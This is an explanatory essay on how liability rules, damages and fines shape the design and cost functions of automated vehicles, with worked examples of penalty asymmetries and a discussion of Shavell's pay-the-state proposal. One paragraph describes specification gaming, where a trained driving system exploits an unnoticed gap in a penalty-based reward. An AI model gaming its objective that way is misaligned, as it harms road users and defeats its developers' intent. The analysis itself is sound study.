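# Liability and penalty rules for automated vehicles that do not reward harmful outcomes

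## How liability reaches the software of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. When the vehicle injures somebody while driving itself, there is no human driver to sue, so the claim goes to a company. This is usually the developer, the firm that designs the driving software. Developers of driverless taxis (robotaxis) tend to run the fleet too. Liability rules determine when the developer pays and how much, and fines and operating permits add further costs. Together, these rules attach costs to many things the vehicle might do on the road, and a developer that wants low legal costs will design the vehicle with them in mind. This is harmless, even useful, as long as worse outcomes cost the developer more. If a worse outcome costs the developer less, it has a reason to build a vehicle that tends toward that outcome.

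### Driverless fleets in late 2026

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, called driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human supervises throughout and remains the driver. At Level 3 the vehicle drives itself while a human stays ready to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no human inside its approved operating zone. Vehicles count as automated from Level 3 up. California's test reporting uses the same threshold, and the annual reports collected by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) exclude all systems below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test*.

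Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest American fleet of automated vehicles. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) reported commercial service in 10 metropolitan areas in February 2026. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) put the number at 15, while a CNN report put it at 13. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cites unnamed sources for the planned growth in its title.

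California publishes the best figures on how much automated vehicles are used. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. Over the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, almost half of them without a rider, and had 201 collisions, or about 6 per million miles. The collision count includes any contact, however slight.

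In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go. The service covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had reached 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. The 30 cities seem to include places where Apollo Go is still testing, such as London, so the number is not directly comparable with Waymo's.

### The rules that decide who pays

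One invented crash will do for all the legal terms: a robotaxi turns right at a junction, hits a cyclist and breaks his leg.

Damages are the money a court orders the liable party to pay. Compensatory damages match the cyclist's loss, so they cover his hospital bill and missed wages. Punitive damages are an additional amount beyond that loss, which a court might award if the developer had known for months that its cars overlooked cyclists on right turns.

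Negligence law makes a party pay only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, according to a law-firm advisory in the National Law Review. The cyclist wins if a careful developer would have made the car check the bicycle lane before turning, but not if no reasonable precaution would have saved him. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*.

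Strict liability removes that inquiry. The developer pays for the leg because its car broke it, whether or not anyone was careless.

The cyclist's own conduct can also matter. Suppose he was riding at night without lights and this helped cause the crash. Under contributory negligence he recovers nothing, while under comparative negligence the court reduces his award, usually by his share of the blame.

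Most suits over automated vehicles are product liability claims, which are brought against the maker of a defective product. The advisory distinguishes a design defect (the software cannot predict what a cyclist will do), a manufacturing defect (this car's sensor was faulty) and a failure to warn (the company never disclosed the conditions its system could not handle). Some product claims work like strict liability and others like negligence. Courts increasingly treat the driving system itself as the product, like brakes or airbags. Plaintiffs have begun to call a vehicle defective whenever it drives worse than a reasonable consumer would expect (Asche 2026, *Autonomous Vehicles*).

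In the United States, liability for automated vehicles is mostly a matter of state law. Asche found no uniform liability framework in March 2026, and the SELF DRIVE Act, the year's main federal bill, would not have created one even if Congress had passed it as drafted. California has gone furthest in adding penalties to damages. Under its Assembly Bill 1777, in effect since 1 July 2026, police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance directly to the company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic rule, and the DMV considers those notices when deciding on permits. A developer therefore faces a penalty schedule, which is the full list of outcomes and violations with the money or permission to operate it would lose for each.

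### Three channels from the law to the road

A penalty can change how an automated vehicle drives only if it first changes at least one of three things the developer controls.

Engineering choices are the broadest category, and include whether to build a system at all, which sensors to fit, how fast the car may go, and how much room it leaves a cyclist. The advisory reports that some automakers have retreated from Level 3 because of the liability risk, but it doesn't name them. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017), an essay that applies the economics of law to robots, gives a more modest example. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, kept the car's speed close to the posted limit. Any other cap would have shifted the risk to passengers and to strangers, so choosing the cap was a moral decision of a sort, but hardly anyone expected Tesla to justify it philosophically, and people assumed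 that its engineers had looked up the law.

Liability has a narrower route through the weights inside the software. A typical planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next, generates many candidate paths several times a second and predicts how other road users will move. It scores each path with a cost function, which adds up weighted terms for factors such as collision risk, crossing a lane marking, hard braking and delay, and then it executes the path with the lowest total. A system that learns to drive by trial and error has a reward function that plays the equivalent role during training. It scores behaviour, and the training process adjusts the software to raise the scores. Legal penalties affect either function only so far as the people who set its numbers take them into account.

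Casey expects developers to do this. He quotes the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who describes robots that multiply the likelihood of each outcome by its magnitude, good or bad, and sum the results. Casey predicts that, in a profit-maximising firm, the magnitude of a bad outcome will come largely from the legal sanction it is likely to bring. He deduces this from economics and does not report finding a dollar figure for damages in any vehicle's planning software. He also concedes that the technology of his day limited how much law a robot could take into account.

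Fleet policy, the last channel, is the easiest to observe because it concerns where the cars go and when they stop. Every developer approves its software for a set of roads and conditions, called the operational design domain, and can shrink that set overnight. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected a possibly impassable flooded stretch on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo responded the same day by excluding more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, well before it had a final repair. Regulators also use this channel. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) cleared Waymo to carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them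 drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

### Holmes's bad man and two sums

Arguments that a company will respond to the penalty and ignore the injury usually start from *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes wanted to separate law from morality, and proposed looking at the law as a "bad man" would. This man has no scruples, but he cares "a good deal to avoid being made to pay money" and wants to stay out of jail. To predict what he will do, one needs to know only what the courts will do to him. Casey emphasizes the optimistic implication that the bad man will behave exactly like a good one if the sanctions are right.

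Economists of law argue that a profit-maximising company anticipates the lawsuits its conduct may bring and takes care up to the point where more care would cost more than it saves. On this account, the company minimises the harm it will have to pay for and disregards harm for which nobody can recover damages in court.

Two sums state the difference exactly. Let *a* be a manoeuvre or a design choice, and let *pᵢ(a)* be the probability that it leads to outcome *i*. Then

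$$\text{expected harm: } H(a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,h_i \qquad\qquad \text{expected liability: } L(a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,\ell_i$$

where *hᵢ* is the harm of outcome *i* to everyone it touches, in money, and *ℓᵢ* is what the developer would have to pay for it. The probabilities are the same in both sums. Only the price attached to each outcome differs. Hand's test for negligence uses the real loss, as in the sum on the left; Casey's point is that a firm designing for profit uses the sum on the right.

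If the developer pays for every harm in full, *L* equals *H*. If it pays half of every harm, *L* is half of *H*, and the developer will spend too little on safety because half the benefit of each precaution goes to other people. But it still has no reason to pick the more harmful of two manoeuvres that cost it the same to carry out, because *L* and *H* rank them in the same order. The order can reverse only when the fraction it pays varies between outcomes.

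In a hypothetical example, a car can pass a parked van wide or close. If it passes wide, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an oncoming car and causing $200,000 of harm, all of which the developer pays. If it passes close, it has the same chance of hitting a pedestrian who steps out, which would cause $500,000 of harm, but courts often blame the pedestrian, so the developer pays $100,000 on average. The expected harm is $20 for the wide pass and $50 for the close one, while the developer's expected liability is $20 for the wide pass and $10 for the close one. A planner that minimises liability therefore passes close, even though this causes more expected harm. The cause is a penalty asymmetry, which means that the difference in liability between two outcomes does not match the difference in harm.

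Casey admits that insurance, bad publicity, regulatory uncertainty and human error all complicate the picture of a developer as a bad man, but he agrees with the legal scholar Margo Schlanger that such factors matter only at the margins. The freeway ban suggests that they matter more than that for a robotaxi company. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, the company said that the recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, so there was little for a court to compensate. Waymo still lost its California freeway business, and it also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order had no force. A bad man with a long view might do the same to protect his permits and reputation in other states, but so might a conscientious company, and the conduct alone does not tell them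 apart. It does show that *ℓᵢ* has to include lost permission to operate, or the sum will miss much of what a developer fears.

### What changes when software drives

Human drivers face the same liability rules, with the same gaps, but few people worry that they will choose whom to hit based on the size of the payout. A driver in an emergency has a second or less to react and doesn't know what a court would award, whereas a developer decides how the vehicle will respond months ahead and can consult engineers and lawyers. The developer can't avoid this decision either. Casey cites the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argue that leaving such situations unprogrammed is itself a decision to give up control over them.

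A software setting is copied to every car in the fleet, so a flaw in it can endanger more people than one driver's careless habit. The recall after the flooded-road incident covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles, all of which were estimated to have the defect. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* describes how cars stalled at dark traffic lights across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, at least five of them in a single intersection. Copying helps with repairs too, since a correction can reach the whole fleet at once. Scale also makes liability calculable. An ordinary driver may go years without a crash and so has no meaningful average to manage. At 201 collisions a quarter in one state, a design change that moves the rate by 5% means about ten more or fewer collisions a quarter, which a developer can budget for.

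The last difference is that human drivers have reasons besides money to avoid injuring people. Most would be horrified to injure someone, and a driver who does so deliberately can go to prison. Software has no conscience and cannot be jailed. The people who write it have consciences, and some could in principle be prosecuted, but they work far from the crash, each on a small part of the system, and often on numbers whose effect on any particular pedestrian they don't know. Moral restraint is therefore weaker, though still present, and deterrence depends more on the penalty schedule.

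A bad result can come about in two ways. In the first, a firm sees that a worse outcome is cheaper and designs for it, as Holmes's bad man would. Casey's essay considers only this case. Somebody at the firm knows what is going on, there may be emails that show it, and the threat of punitive damages may deter them. In the second, the developer means well and builds the legal penalties into a cost function or a reward, perhaps as a reasonable stand-in for harm. Training then produces behaviour that scores well by exploiting a gap nobody had noticed, which researchers call specification gaming. Nobody has a guilty mind, and the developer may learn of the gap only from the crash reports. This can happen only if the objective includes the penalties or something that follows them closely. A system that learns purely by imitating careful human drivers has no such score to exploit.

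Many incidents involve neither. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports two recalls that Waymo filed after the California ban, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone stood to gain from the cars entering a construction zone. They apparently drove in because the software handled closed lanes badly.

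## Where legal penalties and real harms come apart

A developer that minimises expected liability will choose the wrong manoeuvre whenever the law and the harm put two manoeuvres in opposite order. With *H* for expected harm and *L* for expected liability as before, this happens for manoeuvres A and B if

$$H(A)<H(B)\quad\text{but}\quad L(A)>L(B).$$

A does less harm but B costs the developer less, so the vehicle does B. In the parked van case, this happened because courts treated two victims differently. It can also happen with a single victim, if the legal penalty doesn't match the severity of the harm to him.

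### One pedestrian, two manoeuvres

The numbers in this example are invented. A car can no longer avoid hitting a pedestrian, and its planner has two manoeuvres left, each of which will either kill him or injure him severely. Death counts as a harm of 10 and severe injury as 6. The developer's legal penalty is 1 for the death and 4 for the injury.

| | Chance of death | Chance of severe injury | Expected harm | Expected liability |
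|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = **6.4** | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = **3.7** |
| Manoeuvre B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = **8.0** | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = **2.5** |

A planner that minimises liability picks B. The pedestrian's chance of dying rises from 10% to 50%, and the developer saves 1.2.

Higher damages do not help if they rise across the board. Doubling both charges makes A cost 7.4 and B cost 5.0, so B still wins, now by twice the margin. A flat fine of 3 for any serious crash adds 3 to both sides and changes nothing. (Either measure would give the developer more reason to avoid the crash in the first place, which is worth having but is a separate problem.) The choice between A and B depends only on the difference

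$$L(A)-L(B)=(0.1-0.5)\,\ell_{\text{death}}+(0.9-0.5)\,\ell_{\text{injury}}=0.4\,(\ell_{\text{injury}}-\ell_{\text{death}}).$$

Manoeuvre A has the lower expected charge when this is negative, which happens only if the charge for death exceeds the charge for injury. If both charges are 4, both manoeuvres have an expected charge of 4.0. If the charge is 5 for death and 4 for injury, the expected charge is 4.1 for A and 4.5 for B, so the planner picks A.

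Charging more for death than for injury is enough here because both manoeuvres are certain to cause one or the other, but it can fail when a manoeuvre might hurt nobody. Suppose manoeuvre C has a 60% chance of death and a 40% chance of no harm, while manoeuvre D has a 90% chance of severe injury and a 10% chance of no harm. Under the corrected charges of 5 for death and 4 for severe injury, C costs the developer an expected 3.0 and D costs 3.6. The planner therefore picks C, even though its expected harm is 6.0 and D's is 5.4. This happens because death is about 1.67 times as harmful as the injury but costs the developer only 1.25 times as much.

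If harmless outcomes carry no penalty, the only penalty schedule that ranks every possible pair of manoeuvres correctly is a proportional one, where *ℓᵢ* = *k hᵢ* with the same positive *k* for every outcome. If the developer instead pays a smaller fraction of harm 1 than of harm 2, there are always probabilities for which the manoeuvre risking harm 1 has a slightly higher expected harm but a lower expected penalty.

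Comparing a 10% chance of killing a man with a 50% chance matters more for settings that the developer fixes in advance, such as how fast its cars approach a crosswalk with a blocked view, than for a planner's choice in the last half-second before a collision. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2018) points out that a vehicle cannot be certain that a collision is unavoidable or what will follow from either choice, and thinks mundane situations deserve more attention than emergencies. Krügel and Uhl (2022) likewise argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone has made the distribution explicit, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not settle how they should distribute it.

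### Death and lifelong injury

The charges of 1 and 4 are invented, but the way courts measure loss can produce the same order. A person who survives a crash with a spinal injury can claim for lost earnings, pain and decades of care. A dead person cannot claim anything, so American states give the relatives a claim under wrongful-death statutes. These have traditionally compensated the relatives' own loss, above all the money they would have received. Himmelreich calls it a basic principle of American tort law that damages are a function of the income lost to dependents. That measure leaves out the largest part of the harm, the loss of the life itself.

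The reversal therefore exists in current law for some victims. If a car kills a retired man with no dependents, the award may be far smaller than if it paralyses him. This is not a general rule, because the death of a high-earning parent can cost a great deal, and many states also compensate relatives for lost companionship or let the estate sue for suffering before the death. A fatal crash probably also endangers a robotaxi developer's permits more than an injury would, so a death may well be worse for the developer overall, but the damages alone do not guarantee it. The same gap appears in reports of human drivers killing people they had only injured.

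### Poorer districts

If damages rise with the victim's income, endangering a low earner costs a manufacturer less than endangering a high earner. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) note in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that a manufacturer that wanted to keep its liability constant could program its cars to adjust their driving to the average income in a district. The cars would then take more precautions in affluent areas.

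Lim and Taeihagh describe this as a "more extreme scenario", and the support for it is thin. They take it from a single paragraph by Himmelreich, who takes the rule about damages from a 2005 article by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein and cites Casey for the discriminatory incentive. But Casey's essay supplies only the premise that developers minimise liability. It contains no argument about lost earnings, and the application to rich and poor districts seems to be Himmelreich's own. Neither Himmelreich nor Lim and Taeihagh report a developer that does this.

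The argument also makes the odd assumption that a firm wants to hold its liability constant, but the conclusion holds without it. A firm weighs the cost of each precaution against the damages it would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down at a crosswalk costs one cent in lost time and lowers the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 100 million. Where the average award for a death is $2 million, slowing down saves the developer two cents in expected damages, so it programs the car to slow. Where the average award is $500,000, slowing down saves only half a cent, so the developer lets the car keep its speed, even though pedestrians there stand to lose just as much.

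Current law ties damages to income, but vehicles that drive differently by district are hypothetical. Section 3361 of California's Civil Code forbids courts to reduce an award for lost earnings because of the victim's race, ethnicity or gender, but still lets them consider income. A district's average income is also a crude guide to what a crash there will cost. Cleaners and cooks cross streets in business districts where they cannot afford to live, and juries in a poor county could award more than juries in a richer one.

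Evidence that a fleet drove less carefully in poor areas would not show that damages were the reason. Himmelreich cites studies in which human drivers' readiness to yield varied with the pedestrian's age and race and with income. A system that learned by copying such drivers could pick up the same habit even if nobody at the developer had considered damages.

### Victims who are at fault

In Casey's main example, one teenager throws a ball and five others compete to catch it. A bad throw sends it into the road, and all five run after it, out from behind parked cars and into the path of an automated vehicle. The car cannot stop in time. It can either hit the teenagers or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside. Either choice is likely to cause serious injury or death.

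Casey analyses this crash under two legal rules. Under strict liability, the profit-maximising car swerves, because compensating one passenger is cheaper than compensating five teenagers. Under contributory negligence, it carries on, because the careless teenagers recover nothing, while an injured passenger would still have to be compensated. Casey calls the two cases morally indistinguishable, but the change in legal rule reverses what the car does.

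He does not consider comparative negligence, which most American states now use in some form. Suppose that all the injuries are equally serious and that a court puts a share *f* of the blame on the teenagers. Hitting all five then costs 5(1 − *f*) payouts, compared with one for injuring the passenger, so hitting them is cheaper only when *f* exceeds 80%. A pure comparative negligence rule would therefore protect five careless people in most cases. Many states, however, give nothing to a victim who bears more than half the blame (in some states, half is enough). When *f* passes that threshold, the cost of hitting all five drops from about two and a half payouts to zero.

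Full contributory negligence is rarer, though Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still had it in 2025. Even there, a developer could not count on paying nothing. Courts under this rule have traditionally let a careless victim recover if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, and a car that could have swerved arguably had that chance. They also tend to judge children by the care expected at their age, which matters if the teenagers are thirteen. So Casey's second case rests on a real rule, but paying zero is the best result the developer could hope for. Blame can also shift to someone inside the car, as when a system hands control back to a human shortly before a crash.

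Casey calls his arithmetic a "necessary oversimplification", and his caveats about insurance, publicity and technical limits could each change the answer in the ball-game case. If the developer's insurer pays either way and premiums barely move, the developer has little financial reason to prefer one manoeuvre. Publicity about the deaths of five teenagers could cost the developer far more than a payout to one passenger. The calculation is also impossible if the car cannot detect how many people are coming out from behind a parked van.

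Casey maintains that robots whose designers allowed for all of this would be no more ethical, just more nuanced. That is fair as a claim about motives but goes too far as a prediction of results. Bad publicity probably grows with the number of people hurt, whoever was at fault. If so, it ties the developer's costs more closely to the harm and makes the car more likely to swerve, even though the developer's motives haven't changed.

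### Helmets and safer cars

A different problem comes up when some potential victims are better protected than others. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter in the German volume *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines an automated vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Programming the car to hit the rider with the helmet seems reasonable because the other would probably die, but it penalises the responsible rider and may encourage others to ride without helmets. Lin thinks brands known for safety, such as Volvo, might similarly lose sales if their cars became the preferred targets.

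*Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016), a law review article on how vehicles should choose what to hit, reports that a helmet lowers a motorcyclist's risk of death by at least 22% and of brain injury by at least 41%. In some states the rider without a helmet would also be breaking the law, which makes hitting the helmeted rider look even worse. Gurney also cites Noah Goodall, the transport researcher whom Casey quotes, as saying that a vehicle minimising total harm would hit the car with the higher safety rating and that most people would consider this unfair.

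In the helmet case, hitting the helmeted rider does less expected harm and also leads to lower damages, so *H* and *L* agree. The law therefore does not cause the problem, although people often discuss it alongside perverse legal incentives. A developer that paid the full cost of every injury would still have the car hit the helmeted rider. Adding up the injuries in one crash leaves out fairness and how riders will respond. Their response is probably small, because a rider is far less likely ever to be one of two possible targets than to have an ordinary fall or collision, where the helmet still protects him. The unfairness does not depend on how often the case occurs, so it is the better objection.

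A true penalty asymmetry would steer the car toward the bareheaded rider. Some states let a court reduce the award if a missing helmet made the injuries worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the helmeted rider would suffer a harm of 6 and the bareheaded rider a harm of 9, and that the court would cut the bareheaded rider's award by 40%. The developer would then pay 6 for hitting the helmeted rider and 5.4 for hitting the bareheaded one, so it would be cheaper to hit the person who would suffer more. The effect would be similar if the developer owed little for a death, because the bareheaded rider is more likely to die.

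Gurney's version with cars adds property damage. A car with failed brakes must hit either a 2015 Mercedes E-Class or a 2011 Jeep Liberty. The Mercedes cost at least $52,650 new, while a dealer would sell the used Jeep for about $11,584. The Mercedes also had better crash ratings, and the testers warned that a blow to the Jeep's side would probably break the driver's ribs, injure internal organs, or both. Hitting the Jeep would therefore mean a smaller repair bill, but the crash ratings suggest that hitting the Mercedes would cause less injury. Gurney notes that the ratings may mislead here, since heavier vehicles generally protect their occupants better. An expensive repair is a real loss, and charging the developer for it creates no asymmetry as long as the developer pays just as fully for the driver's injuries. If the developer pays for all of the repairs but only part of the injuries,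 the rule protects the owner of the more expensive car by putting the Jeep driver at greater risk.

People can choose their helmets and car models, but not their sex or age. Goodall's figures, quoted by Gurney, also show that in comparable crashes a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A vehicle that used these facts to minimise deaths would steer toward young men. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated vehicles permit minimising damage but forbid discrimination by personal characteristics. Lim and Taeihagh object that ignoring such characteristics may stop the vehicle from minimising damage, and they find it unclear how to reconcile the two aims. Sex and age are clearly personal characteristics, but it is less clear whether wearing a helmet is one.

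### Passengers and bystanders

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, an executive at Mercedes-Benz, implied that the company's future automated vehicles would save the people inside even if pedestrians died as a result. Casey recounts the uproar that followed. Within days the company claimed that the press had misquoted him and that it sought the highest possible safety for all road users.

Most of the pressure to favour passengers is commercial. Gurney imagines two manufacturers, one whose cars will sacrifice the occupant to save a stranger and one whose cars will not, and expects customers to buy from the second. He illustrates the dilemma with a child who trips at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or kill its occupant by hitting the wall. In a poll of readers of Robohub, a robotics website, 64% said the car should hit the child. About a third of them thought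 a car should favour its passengers, and nearly as many said the child was at fault. The poll is weak evidence of what the public wants or would buy, because respondents chose to take part and had no money at stake. Lim and Taeihagh add that risk might shift from richer people to poorer ones if privately owned cars protect their occupants more than shared vehicles do.

No general rule makes a passenger's injury more expensive than a bystander's, but the law may treat the two differently. Section 2100 of California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care" for their safety, whereas a pedestrian can ordinarily demand only reasonable care. If courts hold robotaxi companies to the higher standard, a passenger could win damages for an injury that would not entitle a pedestrian to any, and the developer would have a legal reason to protect the passenger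 first. A company's terms of service can have the opposite effect, because they may send a passenger's claim to private arbitration, while a pedestrian has agreed to no terms and can go to court. Which effect is larger for a robotaxi is an open question.

For bystanders, some liability is much better than none. Gurney describes a car whose brakes fail in a parking lot and whose software is designed to protect only the car and its occupants. It has to hit a loaded shopping cart, a shop or a baby carriage, and it hits the baby carriage because that is the lightest. A car designed to minimise liability would hit the shopping cart instead.

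### Acts and omissions

Many people feel that it is worse to swerve into someone than to let a crash happen. Tort law draws a loosely related distinction, since it generally does not require a stranger to rescue anyone. If courts applied that distinction to driving software, developers would face more liability for swerving than for staying in lane, which would give them a reason to keep their cars in lane even when swerving would do less harm.

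This asymmetry is mostly hypothetical. A car heading toward a pedestrian is already involved in the accident, and its developer designed the response that keeps it in lane just as much as the one that makes it swerve. An extra penalty for swerving would most likely come from a claim for battery, a tort that requires intent. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney considers a plaintiff who argues that the manufacturer was substantially certain its car would one day hit somebody to save more lives. He expects the claim to fail because the programming is too remote from the accident in time and place. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also limits the test of substantial certainty, in part to harm to a particular victim.

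Manufacturers can be liable for omissions in design. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design its vehicle so as "to minimize the effect of accidents", but that manufacturers are not insurers. *Ethical legal dilemmas of self driving cars* (2015), a post on the lawyer's blog Litigation and Trial, argues that the same standard should apply to automated vehicles. If it does, the pedestrian's family in the worked example could argue that software which picks manoeuvre B is defective because A would have hurt him less.

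That argument weighs against the bad man's arithmetic, though it may not be enough. It establishes that the developer must pay, but not how much. A court could condemn the design and still award 1 for a death and 4 for an injury, and the developer has already counted both amounts in the calculation that favours B. The developer's choice changes only if B carries an additional penalty that A does not, and the expected value of that penalty is above 1.2. Punitive damages could provide it. Lemley and Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), observe that legal remedies sometimes aim to restore the victim's position but can also involve moral judgment, punishment and deterrence. Damages therefore need not match harm, and a mismatch can correct an asymmetry as well as create one. However, if the family has only a 1 in 10 chance of proving how the software made its choice, the additional penalty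 must exceed 12 for its expected value to exceed 1.2.

### Harms that nobody traces

The same discount applies to ordinary damages. What the developer expects to pay for an outcome is

$$\ell_i=q_i\,d_i,$$

where *dᵢ* is the award in a successful claim and *qᵢ* is the probability that somebody notices the harm, traces it to the vehicle and wins. Even if *dᵢ* matches the harm exactly, a difference in *qᵢ* is enough to misrank two manoeuvres.

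Take a car that can either scrape a parked vehicle or brake so abruptly that two drivers behind it collide. The scrape does $5,000 of damage, and the owner always recovers it. The collision does $20,000 of damage, but the drivers trace it to the automated vehicle only one time in ten, so the developer expects to pay $2,000. It is cheaper to brake, though this does four times the damage. (These numbers are invented too.)

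Where payment depends on a victim bringing a claim, harms that hardly ever lead to claims go mostly unpenalized, though no legislature designed the rules to have this effect. After a car passes too closely, a cyclist may give up cycling without having suffered an injury that a court would compensate. Himmelreich mentions that how a fleet accelerates and brakes affects traffic noise and emissions. These harms are spread over so many people that none of them has much reason to sue.

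It is unclear how large the gap is for automated vehicles. Their cameras and sensors record far more than a human driver would remember, which should make a direct collision hard to hide. But the developer usually holds the recordings, and a count of the vehicle's own contacts may miss a collision between other vehicles behind it. If the developer uses past claims to set the weights in its cost function, the software will give no weight to any harm that never led to a claim.

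## The case for making developers pay the full cost of every harm

The most direct way to close these gaps is to set every penalty equal to the harm, so that a developer can reduce its liability only by reducing the harm its cars cause. A planner that minimises liability would then pick manoeuvre A for the pedestrian and slow down at crosswalks in poor districts as readily as in rich ones.

The developer would still tolerate harms that cost more to prevent than to pay for, so it would not limit its cars to 10 mph to avoid a few scrapes. But among designs that cost the same to build and run, the least harmful would be the cheapest overall because the developer would pay the least for harm.

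The main advantage of this view is that the authorities need to know very little to apply it. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that a court applying negligence law has to decide what a careful manufacturer would have done, such as whether the sensors should detect black ice or how much testing a modified material needs. Courts will set some of these standards too high and others too low, and will overlook some precautions. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only that the car caused the harm and how large the harm was. The developer knows its software better than any judge, and strict liability gives it a financial reason to improve everything that affects risk, including things no regulator has thought of.

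### When two automated cars collide

Shavell, a Harvard economist who studies law, supports strict liability but argues that the ordinary kind would fail if all vehicles on the road were automated. He keeps that conclusion in the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* (Shavell 2020).

In his example, A's car and B's car collide and each side loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. If nobody is liable, A bears its own $25,000 loss. If each must compensate the other, the two $25,000 payments cancel, and A still bears only half the cost of the crash.

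This affects which car A buys. Suppose the two cars come close enough to crash 50 times a year, and 0.3% of these encounters end in a crash. (Shavell says the real figures would be much lower.) Spending another $1,000 on A's car would reduce the chance to 0.25%, preventing 0.025 crashes a year. That is worth $1,250 to society but only $625 to A, so A does not spend the $1,000. A also travels too much, because each extra 1,000 miles causes $750 of expected harm and A bears only half of it.

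| Rule | A's cost per crash | A's saving from the $1,000 upgrade | A's crash cost per extra 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $625 | $375 |
| Each side pays the other | $25,000 | $625 | $375 |
| Each side pays the state | $50,000 | $1,250 | $750 |

Moving the liability to the manufacturers gives the same result. A's manufacturer pays B and recovers the money from A through a fee per mile. B's manufacturer pays A for A's loss, so A bears only the fee, which reflects just $25,000 per crash. In Shavell's model, strict liability does not lead manufacturers to build safer cars, because they already have a reason to without it. When there is no liability, buyers bear their own losses and will pay more for a car that crashes less.

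Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay damages to the state. A's manufacturer pays the state $25,000 for B's loss and passes the cost on to A, who also bears their own $25,000 loss. A faces the full $50,000, so A buys the upgrade and takes only trips worth the risk.

Under a negligence rule, manufacturers are liable to the other party in a crash only when their car falls below the proper safety level, so they build to that level and pay nothing. But their customers then bear only their own losses, not the other party's, so they travel too much.

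The finding that strict liability makes no difference depends on Shavell's assumption that buyers know how safe each car is. He argues that independent bodies would test cars sold in large numbers. But a robotaxi passenger comparing two apps probably sees the fare and the waiting time, not the crash rate. If customers cannot judge safety, a developer without liability has little reason to make its cars safer, and ordinary strict liability is a large improvement.

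Ordinary strict liability can also create a penalty asymmetry, because the developer pays half of the loss in some crashes and all of it in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car must either collide with another company's automated car, causing a $25,000 loss on each side, or hit a cyclist, causing a $30,000 loss. The developer pays $25,000 for the collision, because the other company compensates its own passenger, but $30,000 for hitting the cyclist. The developer therefore prefers the collision, which does $20,000 more harm.

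Payment to the state does not necessarily correct this, because the developer's bills are still $25,000 and $30,000. The collision becomes the more expensive choice only if the developer also counts its own passenger's uncompensated loss, which it will do only if customers notice such losses and pay less for its rides.

### Who should receive the money

In the conference abstract *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, Wagner calls the idea of paying the state "so outlandish" that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He traces the idea to a 1990 article in which Finsinger and Pauly proposed a similar, general "double liability rule." Wagner thinks the issue matters beyond automated vehicles because, if Shavell is right, legal systems have been wrong for two thousand years to make one party compensate another. He asks whether good incentives require leaving victims uncompensated,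 but does not answer the question in the abstract.

In Shavell's own setting, compensating passengers does not seem to reduce safety, because they have no influence on the driving. Suppose each of the two developers paid the state $50,000, the whole loss from the crash, and the state gave each of the two passengers $25,000 and kept the remaining $50,000. Each developer would face the full cost, and fares would reflect it, so passengers would also take the right number of trips. The developers' incentives would no longer depend on what customers know about crash rates.

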